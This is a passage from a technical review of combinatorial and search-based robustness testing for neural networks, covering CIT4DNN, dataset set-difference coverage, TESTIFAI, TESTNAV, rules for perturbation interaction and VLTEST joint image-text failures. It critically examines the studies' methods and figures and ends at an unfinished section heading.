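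Dola's group illustrate the steps with four test images of simple shapes. One is completely black, and the detector rejects it. Each of the other three becomes a point with five latent numbers. Each number has four intervals, so there are 20 intervals to cover at strength 1. The three images cover 11 of them, or 55%. Two more images, which the decoder can generate, would cover the other nine.

### Building tests from the latent space

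Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, reversed the process to generate tests. Their tool, CIT4DNN, builds a covering array whose columns are latent numbers and whose levels are intervals. For each row, it picks a random point within the intervals, and the decoder turns that point into an image. The tester again chooses a shell, which can now be a thin outer one containing rare images.

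A small example with two latent numbers shows how the shell restricts the array. Each number has four intervals, with boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, so the plane divides into 16 rectangles. The tester wants points in the shell, between 2.898 and 3.255 from the centre. The four innermost rectangles are too close to the centre, which leaves 12. An array of strength 1 must contain every interval of each number using only those 12 rectangles. Dola's group give an array of six rows. Four of those rows already contain every interval, although the group say that all six are necessary.

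A row can also lie only partly inside the shell. In one row of the example, the first number is between −0.67 and 0 and the second is above 0.67. A random point from that row was too close to the origin to be in the shell, so a solver moved it to (−0.2, 3.0), which is in the same rectangle and about 3.007 from the origin. The tool therefore does not have to generate many images and discard most of them.

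The array depends on the number of latent dimensions, not on what they represent, so testers can reuse one array for different datasets. They can also shuffle its columns to get new tests, because every column has the same intervals and a point's distance from the centre does not depend on the order of its coordinates.

CIT4DNN used strength 3 and 20 intervals on five image collections, which had between 8 and 30 latent numbers. The arrays for the common region, containing 99% of the probability, had between about 13,500 and 29,700 rows. The minimum from the $v^t$ rule is 8,000. For each collection, Dola's group ran two networks on the generated images and counted a failure when the networks disagreed, with a tolerance for numerical outputs. The rare region in this table lies between target densities of 0.9999 and 0.999999:

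| Images | Failures, common region | Failures, rare region |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| Clothing and other fashion items | 24.4% | 27.0% |
| Digits in natural scenes | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| Runways seen from an aircraft | 12.9% | 17.0% |
| Simulated driving | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Rare images caused more failures in four of the five collections. Some of these failures may not be faults, because nobody supplied correct answers. For example, a rare digit may be so badly formed that people would also disagree about which digit it is.

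Random sampling from the latent space reached full three-way coverage of the common region, but used 3.3 to 7.2 times as many images as the array. In the rare region, it missed between 3% and 15% of the triples after an hour. So the array is an efficient way to achieve this kind of coverage. But the comparison measured coverage and time, not failures, so it does not show that the array finds more errors per test.

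The value of full coverage also depends on how well the generator represents real images. On a standard measure of similarity, 90% of the real runway test images had a generated image close by, but only 27% of the driving ones did. An array can therefore cover every triple in the driving generator's latent space and still miss most of the variety in the real images.

For robustness testing, the filter for unfamiliar images is a bigger limitation. If the training data contain no images of heavy rain at night, the autoencoder can't learn that condition, and the detector may reject a photograph of it. A test set could then score 100% without including it. The method measures how well tests cover the kinds of input in the training data, but perturbation tests often target conditions missing from those data.

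### Coverage of an existing dataset

Counting named combinations in existing data needs no second network. Write $D^t$ for the set of t-way combinations in a dataset D, and $U^t$ for all the valid ones. The t-way coverage of D is

$$\frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

Bosch's researchers calculated this score at strength 2 for their street photographs. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a relative version, set difference combinatorial coverage, for comparing two datasets. For new data B and training data A, it is

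$$\frac{|B^t\setminus A^t|}{|B^t|}$$

where the numerator counts the combinations that B contains and A does not. Here a high score is bad news. A score of 0 means that the training data contain every combination in the new data, and a score of 1 means that they contain none.

Suppose that the training photographs for the driving network come in five conditions:

| Light | Rain | Motion blur | Sensor noise |
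|---|---|---|---|
| day | none | none | none |
| day | light | none | none |
| day | heavy | mild | none |
| dusk | none | mild | low |
| night | none | strong | high |

The photographs contain every level of every family but only 26 of the 54 pairs, a pairwise coverage of 48%. Checking one family at a time would not reveal the missing pairs.

The car is then used in a rainy city, where it takes photographs in two conditions: dusk with light rain, mild blur and low noise, and night with heavy rain, strong blur and high noise. Together these conditions contain 12 pairs. The training data have six of them, such as night with strong blur, but lack the six that involve rain. These are light rain with dusk, with mild blur and with low noise, and heavy rain with night, with strong blur and with high noise. The set difference is therefore 6/12, or 50%. A tester can describe most of the gap by saying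 that the training photographs show rain only by day and without noise.

Both scores depend heavily on t:

| t | Coverage of the training data | New combinations absent from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| 2 | 26 of 54 (48%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| 3 | 19 of 108 (18%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| 4 | 5 of 81 (6%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. Of the 26 pairs in the training data, 20 are absent from the rainy city, which gives 77% instead of 50%. A tester worried about unfamiliar conditions needs the 50% figure, which is the share of the rainy city's pairs that are absent from the training data.

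Neither score considers how often a combination occurs. One photograph of heavy rain at night among a million would cover that pair, although a network would probably learn little from it. NIST has also published measures that count frequencies, and Kuhn, Kacker and Lei list them on the page *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*.

### The link between dataset coverage and errors

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on 9,000 upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it belongs to a group of digits with closed loops, how dark the image is (in four bands), and which of 25 regions of an autoencoder's latent space contains it. Each image therefore has six pairs of values. They calculated the set difference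 in both directions:

| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright pairs absent from rotated images | Rotated pairs absent from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Cody's group emphasise the third column, which rises steadily as accuracy falls. The last column measures how much of the new data is unfamiliar to the network, which is what a tester would most like to know. That figure barely changes between 15° and 90°, while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%.

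The set difference worked better for picking out hard images. At every angle, the network did worse on images with at least one pair missing from the training data. At 45°, it classified 18% of these images correctly, compared with 49% of images whose six pairs were all in the training data. At 15°, the figures were 81% and 96%.

This result depends on the choice of factors. When Cody's group left out the autoencoder region, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because the loops and the darkness hardly change when a digit is rotated. With the region included, some missing pairs may come close to describing the error itself. A 6 rotated far enough to lie among the 9s in latent space is an unfamiliar pair of digit and region, and a classifier will probably label it a 9. The digit is one of the factors, so the tester must also know the correct label before computing the score.

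Cody's group present their results as a rebuttal of *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. That 2019 critique argued that most possible combinations of neuron values come from adversarial inputs, and that coverage does not correlate with errors on natural inputs. Cody's group avoid the problem of unnatural combinations by comparing two real datasets, but they measured properties of the data rather than neurons. They showed that this kind of coverage can be related to errors, but this does not weaken the case against neuron coverage.

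*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, an abstract by NIST and Virginia Tech researchers, supports the same conclusion with larger images. It describes two sets of satellite images for detecting aircraft, one with 21,151 images and the other with 10,849. A model trained on the larger set lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger. The researchers say the set difference could have predicted this, but their evidence is a single pair of datasets, and they made the point after seeing the result.

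Adding data with missing combinations does not automatically improve a network. When Cody's group further trained their network on only rotated images with missing pairs, its accuracy did not improve, and mixing such images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Katragadda, Cody and colleagues used missing combinations to choose which examples from six datasets people should label. The best of their methods, which also accounted for the model's uncertainty, came first in six trials, and an existing method that ignores coverage came first in seven.

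### How the criteria compare

| Criterion | Meaning of the best score | Can a tester name a gap? | Link to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron combinations (*DeepCT*) | The tests produced every on–off pattern of any t neurons in a layer | Only by neuron number | No consistent link for single neurons, and little evidence for combinations |
| Input distribution coverage | The tests contain every possible t-way combination of latent intervals | Seldom in words, but the decoder can generate an example | Strong, but different for each network |
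| t-way coverage of a dataset | The data contain every valid t-way combination of the listed conditions | Yes | Unknown for Bosch's street photographs |
| Set difference | The training data contain every t-way combination in the new data | Yes, if the factors have names | Images with missing pairs were harder in the digit experiment |

Dataset coverage makes gaps easy to name because someone has listed the conditions, but like coverage of perturbation settings, it misses conditions that nobody listed. A dataset that nobody has labelled for low sun can score 100% without containing any low-sun examples. Adding an autoencoder region, as Cody's group did, can pick up unlisted changes, but the resulting gaps are harder to interpret, such as "digit 6 in region 14".

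The best evidence on input distribution coverage comes from *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023), which compared the coverage scores of many test sets with the share of faults each set revealed, using seven networks and six image collections. The two were strongly related, but the relation was usually nonlinear and varied widely between networks, so a score of 80% could mean thorough testing for one network and poor testing for another.

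They dealt with this by fitting a separate formula for each network, using its training data, to convert a coverage score into a predicted share of faults. The predictions based on input distribution coverage followed the true shares closely ($R^2$ of at least 0.90), with a typical error of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the formula predicts that a test set reveals 70% of the faults, the true figure could easily be 50% or 90%. Mutation testing, which scores a test set by how many deliberately altered copies of the network it can tell apart from the original, halved the typical error to 0.09.

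These predictions do not require labels for the new test set, so a tester can reject a poor set before paying people to label it. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang cite the evidence against neuron coverage and instead judge test suites by the failures they expose. Failures are what a tester cares about, but finding them requires running the model and checking its answers.

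## The case for predicting or searching instead of covering

A tester draws up a covering array before running any tests, so early results cannot change which configurations come next. Two methods from 2026, both from a research group based mainly at Northeastern University London, try to do better by using the results. They treat robustness as a surface with one score for each configuration. *TESTIFAI* predicts part of the surface, and *TESTNAV* searches it. Neither study compared its method with a covering array.

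### Predicting triples from pairs

*TESTIFAI* uses an idea from tomography, which reconstructs a solid object from flat projections, as in a CT scan. Here, the configurations of order 1 and 2 serve as the projections. With three families at six levels, the method runs the 91 configurations of order 2 or lower and predicts the 125 of order 3.

The program applies each of the 91 configurations to the test inputs, stopping early if the score has settled. For every input it runs, it records the three severity levels and whether the network's answer was right. Without early stopping, 10,000 images would give 910,000 records. A random forest then learns to predict the chance of a right answer from the three levels.

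The tester can get the average score over any region of the surface, such as "zoom above level 2, or brightness at level 5 with blur at level 1". The average weights every configuration in the region equally, however rare it is in use. The forest can estimate how many photographs will fail but not which ones, because the records contain nothing about the photographs themselves.

### How the forest fills the gap

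A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits its training records into smaller and smaller groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether blur is above level 2. The tree's predicted score for a new configuration is the share of right answers in the group that configuration falls into.

The trees in a forest usually differ because each one trains on a random sample of the records and considers only some of the factors at each question. Arif and colleagues turned off both kinds of randomness. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier*, which they used, trees grown this way can differ only where two questions are equally good, so their 100 trees should behave much like one tree.

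By default, the library also lets trees grow until no group can be divided further. Arif's group mention no limit on size, and if they kept the default, we can work out what the forest predicts for a triple such as night, heavy rain and strong blur. No training record has more than two families above level 0, so every record with both darkness and blur is free of rain. Once a tree has separated out those records, no question about rain can divide them. The triple therefore lands in the same group as night with strong blur and gets that pair's measured score.

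For the same reason, each tree's prediction for any triple is the score of one of the three pairs in it. Suppose the network scores 0.80 for night with heavy rain, 0.75 for heavy rain with strong blur and 0.70 for night with strong blur. The forest's prediction for all three together will be between 0.70 and 0.80, even if the true score is 0.30. The early questions in a tree tend to be about the most harmful families, so the family left out of the prediction will often be a less harmful one.

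*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu, 2019) explains why a random forest cannot predict values outside the range of outcomes in its training data: each prediction is a weighted average of those outcomes. When the paper used a forest to forecast corn yields in Iowa, no forecast could exceed the highest past yield, although yields had been rising for years. For 2015, the forest's typical error was slightly more than 10% larger than that of ordinary linear regression. The paper's remedy is to fit a regression to capture the overall trend, then train the forest on the remaining errors. A similar step might help *TESTIFAI*, because a regression can extend the downward trend from single perturbations and pairs to triples. Arif's group tried several other kinds of model in preliminary experiments and chose the forest because it needed the fewest measurements, but they did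 not set out to find the best predictor.

### How close the predictions came

To check the predictions, Arif's group also ran every configuration on five benchmarks:

| Task | Inputs | Accuracy on clean inputs | Families | Inferences saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 98.4% | brightness, zoom, motion blur | 73% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10,000 | 94.7% | shot noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 62% |
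| Objects in driving scenes | 1,000 | 82.2% | translation, scale, contrast | 73% |
| German traffic signs | 12,630 | 97.6% | darkening, codec errors, blur | 83% |
| Pairs of questions with the same or different meanings | 1,000 | 91.2% | synonyms, typing errors, contractions | 58% |

Skipping the triples saves 58% on every benchmark, and early stopping accounts for the rest.

For the small photographs and the question pairs, every predicted score was within 0.05 of the true one. Over all five benchmarks, more than 90% were within 0.1. This includes the configurations that the forest had trained on, where errors are close to zero. If all the larger errors were among the triples, as seems likely, up to 17% of the scores predicted for triples could be off by more than 0.1.

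The main result is an aggregate error below 7%, in which the errors of individual configurations can partly cancel. Prediction is harder in the region where all three families are at level 3 or above, because all 27 configurations there are triples and the forest had no measurements of them. On the worst benchmark, its estimate of the average score in this region was off by 0.109. The direction of this error is unclear, because the paper defines errors as predicted minus actual scores but describes positive errors as underestimates. If the forest works as described above, it will overestimate robustness whenever the third perturbation does further damage.

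These errors are small for such a limited predictor, which suggests that on these benchmarks a third perturbation usually changed the score little once two others were present. Some severe pairs may already have reduced accuracy so far that a third perturbation could not reduce it much further. Predictions were worse for digits and traffic signs, although these had at least ten times as many inputs as the driving scenes and question pairs. Arif and colleagues conclude that predictability depends more on how regularly the network responds to combined perturbations than on the number of inputs.

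The reported accuracy may be slightly too high, because the group chose the forest's settings by measuring their error on actual results for triples. A tester who uses the method to avoid running triples would not have those results. The group's tests with four families partly check this, since they include configurations of order 4. In those tests, the method runs 171 of the 1,296 configurations and predicts the results of the other 1,125, and the average error was similar to that with three families.

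Arif's group acknowledge that the method can go wrong if a network has higher-order effects that do not show up in single perturbations or pairs. They recommend adding some triples to the training data when a tester suspects such effects, and found that this improves predictions. But a tester who has only the low-order results may have no reason to suspect them, and the group leave detecting these effects automatically to future work.

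### Low orders first, or a random sample?

A tester could also train the forest on configurations picked at random from the whole space. The group compared this with running the lowest orders first, at training sizes from 10% of the configurations upwards, and repeated each run ten times. In each case, the forest predicted the remaining configurations. Starting with the lowest orders gave smaller errors throughout, with three families and with four. On most benchmarks, it reached good accuracy after 20–30% of the space.

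The result supports testing low orders first, but the two forests had to predict different configurations. One had triples and quadruples left over, and the other had a mixture. The settings may also have favoured the low-order approach, because the group selected them for predicting triples.

A covering array would have been a harder baseline to beat than a random sample. For three families at six levels, 36 rows cover every pair. If the levels are numbered 0 to 5, with 0 meaning the family is absent, and the third level is the sum of the first two modulo 6, then 20 of those rows apply all three families. Training the forest on this array would include triples from the start and take 36 runs instead of 91. Whether those 20 triples would improve its predictions more than measurements of pairs alone is an open question.

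### Severe failures on recognisable inputs

*TESTNAV* searches for configurations that greatly reduce the network's performance while keeping the input similar to the original, rather than trying to estimate every score. These aims conflict because stronger perturbations usually do more damage but also distort the input more. An invented example with five configurations shows how the method handles this conflict. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical to the original.

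| | Configuration | Accuracy lost | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mild blur | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | dusk, mild blur | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C | heavy rain | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| D | night, heavy rain | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| E | night, heavy rain, strong blur, high noise | 0.60 | 0.10 |

B does more damage than C and leaves the image more similar, so a tester looking for meaningful failures has no reason to prefer C. In optimisation terms, B dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Nothing dominates A, B, D or E, so these four form the Pareto front. Moving from one of them to another always improves one measure and worsens the other.

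The front includes its two ends, A and E. A barely affects the network, and E may be an image that no viewer could recognise either. Arif's group accept that how useful these extremes are depends on the purpose of the test, and their method leaves the tester to judge their value.

### The search loop

*TESTNAV* uses NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm from 2002. The search runs as follows:

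1. It picks 110 configurations at random, then measures the accuracy lost and the similarity for each one.
2. It creates up to 110 new configurations by mixing the levels of existing ones (crossover) and changing some levels at random (mutation). It rounds any fractional level to a whole one.
3. It measures the new configurations, reusing the result if it has already measured one.
4. It sorts old and new configurations together into successive fronts. The first contains those that nothing dominates, the second those that only the first front dominates, and so on.
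5. It keeps the best 110, filling the places front by front, and returns to step 2.

If the last front admitted has too many members to fit, the search keeps those furthest from their neighbours, as measured by crowding distance. In the example, a search with room for only three of the four would keep both ends and D, because B has closer neighbours. This stops the search from collecting many near-identical trade-offs.

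Arif and colleagues tested the search on four benchmarks, each with four families of perturbations at six levels. One consisted of 10,000 small photographs altered with speckle noise, glass blur, brightness changes and pixelation. Another used the 1,000 question pairs from *TESTIFAI*, with added or missing punctuation as a fourth family. The other two were HumanEval and MBPP, with 164 and 974 programming problems, altered with typing errors, changes of case, extra or missing spaces, and line breaks.

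They measured similarity in two ways on each benchmark, which gives eight fronts. For photographs, SSIM compares each altered image with its original, and KID compares the altered images as a group with the originals. For text and code, chrF counts shared sequences of characters, and BERT-F1 compares a language model's internal representations of the texts. They ran all 1,296 configurations on every benchmark to find the true fronts.

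### Simpler searches often did better

They compared *TESTNAV* with three alternatives. Random search visits configurations in random order. Greedy search starts from a random configuration and repeatedly changes one level by one step, as long as this improves a single score, the smaller of the damage and the similarity. The genetic algorithm uses the same crossover and mutation as *TESTNAV* but ranks configurations by that single score.

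The table gives the share of the true front that each search had found, averaged from the first configuration to the last. A search in random order scores about 0.5, and higher values mean a search found the front sooner.

| Benchmark and similarity measure | *TESTNAV* | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Photographs, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
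| Question pairs, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP, chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

*TESTNAV* came first in three of the eight cases. It was clearly the best on photographs, while greedy search or the genetic algorithm did better on most of the text and code. Arif's group explain this difference by arguing that *TESTNAV* helps when the front is broad. The sizes of the fronts only partly fit this explanation, because the largest front, with 30 configurations, was for MBPP with BERT-F1, where greedy search did best.

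*TESTNAV* also had an advantage in tuning. The group tried 64 combinations of search settings on these same benchmarks, picked the one that recovered the known fronts most reliably, and gave the genetic algorithm the same settings without tuning it separately. A tester with a new network couldn't choose settings this way, because there would be no known front to compare against.

To find an entire front, *TESTNAV* had to run between 35.8% and 89.3% of the space, or about 460 to 1,160 configurations. At best, it found the whole front 2.15 times as early as a rival that also did so. At the upper end, it ran almost as many configurations as a random order, which finds the last member of a front this size after about 1,200 on average. In real use, the tester also cannot know when the front is complete. A partial front may still be useful, since it can include several severe failures.

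Chance partly determines the true fronts on the smaller benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score has a standard error of up to about three percentage points, and a single problem changes it by 0.6 points. One or two problems could therefore determine whether a configuration is on the HumanEval front.

### Orders on the fronts

Running all 1,296 configurations also shows how many perturbations the non-dominated configurations combine:

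| Front | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| Photographs, KID | 4 | 7 | 14 | 2 | 27 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 20 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| MBPP, chrF | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 24 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 30 |

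Of the 170 places on the eight fronts, 78 (46%) belong to configurations of order 3 or 4. A tester who stopped at pairs would miss these. A configuration's place on a front does not show that its perturbations interact, since small separate losses can add up.

Even so, configurations of order 1 and 2 make up only 13% of the space but 54% of the places. Running them all, as *TESTIFAI* does, would take 171 tests and find between 25% and 78% of each front. Arif's group argue that fixed test sequences of this kind do not work, because similarity does not fall steadily as perturbations are added, but they did not compare their method with one. Testers could also use results from other models to decide which tests to run first, an approach that Wan and Wang compared with pairwise covering arrays.

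Which configurations are on the front depends heavily on the similarity measure. For the same photographs and network, the front includes six configurations of order 3 or 4 with SSIM and 16 with KID. Anyone who reports "the worst realistic combinations" therefore also has to report how they measured realism.

### Other signals to guide the search

When the search used only one of its two objectives, damage, its scores on the measure above fell to between 0.185 and 0.384, worse than random order. It ran its early tests on heavily distorted inputs, while most of the front lies elsewhere.

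When similarity was the search's only objective, it scored between 0.612 and 0.771. The top of that range is higher than any of *TESTNAV*'s eight scores. Arif's group conclude that both objectives are necessary, but this result suggests a method that needs less computation. Measuring similarity does not require running the network under test, so a tester could rank all 1,296 configurations by similarity, then run the network on them starting with the most similar. Preparing the inputs would still take time, but for a large model it would take much less time than inference.

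On the photographs, the group also tried seven signals that others have used to select individual inputs, with each signal as the only objective. Four were forms of neuron coverage, one was the network's uncertainty about its answer, and two measured how unusual an input is compared with the training data. The best was a finer version of neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's normal range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. With SSIM as the similarity measure, it eventually found 90% of the front, while *TESTNAV* found 99.3%. With KID, both found 99.3%. The two weakest signals under SSIM were another form of neuron coverage, which found 50%, and one of the measures of unusualness, which found 58%.

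Neuron coverage does better here than the earlier evidence would suggest, but the result is weak evidence about efficiency, because each search could propose 6,480 configurations, counting repeats, in a space of 1,296. A signal that simply favours new kinds of activity may find the front by visiting most of that space. The comparison also somewhat favours *TESTNAV*, which directly optimises the two quantities that define the front, while the other signals were designed for different purposes.

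*TESTNAV* chooses from fixed severity levels and gives each configuration one score for the whole test set. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) instead runs a separate search for each image and its written instruction. The search can set each perturbation to any strength between 0 and 1, within a limit on the total. Its three separate objectives are poor predictions, small changes to the image and small changes to the text. This can find failures that fall between two fixed levels, but the images are not all tested on the same configurations, so the results do not give a score for a condition such as "heavy rain at night".

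### The price of giving up the guarantee

For four families at six levels, the number of configurations that each approach runs differs widely:

| Approach | Configurations run | What the tests are certain to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise covering array | 37 | every pair of levels |
| *TESTIFAI* | 171 | every pair of levels, with no other family applied |
| Covering array of strength 3 | 216 | every triple of levels |
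| *TESTNAV*, to find a whole front | about 460–1,160 | no particular combination |
| Everything | 1,296 | every configuration |

*TESTIFAI* uses 171 tests that contain every pair of levels, so they form a covering array of strength 2, though a very long one. The extra runs let the tester see each pair in isolation and tell which pair caused a low score, which the 37-row array seldom allows. The tester also gets an estimate for every untested configuration. However, no test applies three perturbations at once. An array of strength 3 would include every triple and would need 45 more tests than *TESTIFAI*.

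The method also looks less attractive as the number of families grows. With ten families at six levels, it would need 1,176 configurations, compared with 51 for a pairwise array. If its forest still worked as described above, its prediction for an image with all ten perturbations would be the score for just two of them. Arif's group tested at most four families.

*TESTNAV* gives up more. Its 110 random starting configurations contain about 96% of the 216 pairs of levels on average, but nothing ensures that later rounds will cover the rest. The search also does not produce a fair average score. It gives the tester a ranked list of failures on inputs that still resemble the originals, which is more useful for finding weaknesses to fix than a list of covered pairs.

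A tester can restore the pairwise guarantee without adding tests by including the 37 rows of a covering array among the 110 starting configurations. Tuncali's group similarly ran a covering array of driving scenes before searching around its most promising rows, but Arif's group started only from random configurations.

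## Whether co-occurring perturbations interact, and how many at a time

A pairwise array works if two families are enough to make the network fail, whatever the mechanism. *TESTIFAI*'s forest instead requires the scores for pairs to determine the scores for triples.

Suppose a network's score for the right answer on a photograph is 3 higher than its score for the best wrong answer. This lead is called the margin. Darkness, rain and blur each reduce the margin by 1.2. Any two of them leave 0.6, so the network still answers correctly, but all three bring the margin to −0.6 and the network fails. This failure needs all three perturbation families, so a pairwise array may miss it. The families don't interact, because each reduces the margin by the same amount as it does alone, and a tester who knew the three separate losses could have predicted the failure by adding them up.

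### The rule decides what counts as an interaction

Arif and colleagues illustrate the product rule with the example of a network that scores 0.9 at dusk, 0.8 in heavy rain and 0.7 under strong blur. The rule predicts a score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for all three together. They give no clean accuracy for the example, so we assume it is 0.95.

The product rule goes wrong when the network already misclassifies some clean images. A harmless perturbation leaves the score at 0.95, and the rule then predicts 0.90 for two harmless perturbations together. For the driving-scene network in *TESTIFAI*, with its clean accuracy of 82.2%, three harmless perturbations would give a predicted score of 0.56. Dividing every score by the clean accuracy c before multiplying removes this error:

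$$c\times\frac{0.9}{c}\times\frac{0.8}{c}\times\frac{0.7}{c}=\frac{0.504}{c^2}=0.558$$

To decide whether measured scores fit the product rule, Arif and colleagues propose a chi-squared test. For each configuration σ, it divides the gap between the measured score $\hat r_\sigma$ and the predicted score $r_\sigma$ by the standard error for N inputs, then squares the result. The test statistic is the sum over all configurations:

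$$\chi^2=\sum_\sigma\frac{(\hat r_\sigma-r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma(1-r_\sigma)/N}$$

If the perturbations act independently, each configuration contributes about 1 to the sum on average. For the 75 configurations of order 2 in a three-family test, the sum would then exceed 96 by chance only 5% of the time. If dusk with heavy rain scores 0.75 on 1,000 photographs and the rule predicts 0.72, that configuration contributes 4.5, which looks like evidence against independence.

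However, the test treats the prediction of 0.72 as exact, although it is the product of two measured scores. If those scores came from separate samples of 1,000 photographs, the prediction would be almost as uncertain as the measurement, and a gap of 0.03 would not be unusual. The test can therefore indicate dependence when the gap is only sampling error.

Arif's group also suggest that if all three pairs of families are independent, the triple is likely to be independent too. This is a reasonable guess, but pairwise independence does not guarantee it. A network could score 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 on the three pairs, exactly as the product rule predicts, and still score only 0.2 on the triple.

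The additive rule predicts the joint drop in accuracy by summing the single drops. In the example, the drops of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 total 0.45, so the predicted accuracy is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. Testers often report the measured joint drop divided by the sum of the single drops. A ratio above 1 means the combination does more damage than the rule predicts. The rule fails for large drops because accuracy cannot go below zero. For two perturbations that each lower accuracy by 0.5, it would predict an accuracy of −0.05, so their ratio has to be below 1.

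The margin rule adds up losses of margin, as in the photograph above. It applies to one input at a time, so predicting a robustness score from it requires an assumption about how margins vary between photographs. Suppose they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each perturbation lowers every photograph's margin by the same amount. The scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 correspond to average margins of 1.64, 1.28, 0.84 and 0.52. Measured from 1.64, the three losses are 0.36, 0.80 and 1.12. Together they lower the average margin to −0.64, so the network would get 26% of the photographs right.

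Now suppose that the tester runs all three perturbations together and measures 0.53:

| Rule | Predicted score | The measured 0.53 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.50 | slightly milder than predicted |
| Product after dividing by clean accuracy | 0.56 | slightly harsher |
| Sum of the accuracy drops | 0.50 | slightly milder (ratio 0.93) |
| Sum of the margin losses | 0.26 | much milder |
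| Lowest single score | 0.70 | harsher |

The last row assumes that only the most harmful perturbation does damage. The same result can therefore count as evidence that perturbations reinforce each other or that they partly cancel, depending on the rule used. None of these rules is correct for every network.

### Failures that need both an image change and a text change

In *VLTEST*, Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) tested vision-language models on altered images with reworded questions or captions. Each joint test has four matched inputs: the seed, the image change alone, the text change alone, and both together. They attribute a failure to the combination only if the model handles each change correctly on its own but fails on the joint input. A separate vision-language model must also judge that the right answer is the same for all four inputs.

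The image changes come from a network that encodes a picture as a grid of 1,024 cells, each filled with one of 8,192 "visual words". The generator replaces the picture's 15 most common words with others, then decodes the grid. Encoding and decoding can alter colours or small details even when no words are replaced, so Duan's group use the decoded version of the seed image in all four inputs to ensure that they differ only in the intended changes.

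In one case, the generator altered the shade and texture of a tennis court, and the caption changed from "two women" to "two females". The model correctly judged that the caption matched the picture after either change alone, but not after both.

The main experiment covered six task-model pairs, with 100 seeds per pair and 1,000 joint tests per seed. Each joint test combined changes that the model had passed separately. Depending on the pair, 9% to 20% of these tests produced a failure that only the combination could explain. For four older general-purpose models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range was 11% to 25%. Wan and Wang's *M3-Test*, which uses ordinary corruptions such as blur and typing errors, found far lower rates for two of its models, so the frequency depends heavily on the kind of change.

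The model's output differed from the accepted answers in 110,152 joint tests, but the judge did not count 22.5% of these as joint failures. It rejected 19.7% because of the joint input itself, usually because the right answer had changed, and 2.8% because of one of the single-change inputs. In 8.3% of the 110,152 tests, each change alone preserved the right answer but the two together altered it, so checking the changes separately would not have caught the problem. People who reviewed samples of the accepted joint failures agreed with about 90% to 95% of them, depending on the task.

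Duan and colleagues then applied the margin rule to the accepted failures. Write η for the margin of the best accepted answer over the wrong answer that the model gave on the joint input. The rule predicts

$$\eta_{\text{both}}=\eta_{\text{image}}+\eta_{\text{text}}-\eta_{\text{seed}}$$

Suppose the margin is 3.0 on the seed, 1.2 after the image change and 1.0 after the text change. If the two effects add, the margin on the joint input is 1.2 + 1.0 − 3.0 = −0.8, so the model should fail even without an interaction. If the single-change margins are instead 2.5 and 2.0, the predicted margin is +1.5, and a failure on the joint input counts as an interaction.

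By this rule, 16.5% of the 84,768 failures with usable output scores were interactions. The share ranged from 13.8% for a model answering questions about images to 22.6% for one judging statements about pairs of images. In the other 83.5%, the separate losses from the two changes added up to enough to cause the failure. The interaction contrast, which is the measured joint margin minus the predicted one, was typically slightly positive. This means that even among the cases that failed, the two changes together usually did a little less damage than the sum of their separate losses.

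The 16.5% is a share of failures, not of combinations. Joint tests that the model passed may also depart from the rule, but Duan's group did not analyse those. The share also depends on their choice to add losses in log-probabilities rather than in probabilities. The 85,390 accepted failures are far from independent, because they come from at most 600 pairings of a model with a seed. Every test has just two factors, so the experiment provides no evidence about combinations of three.

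### Ten pairs on one model

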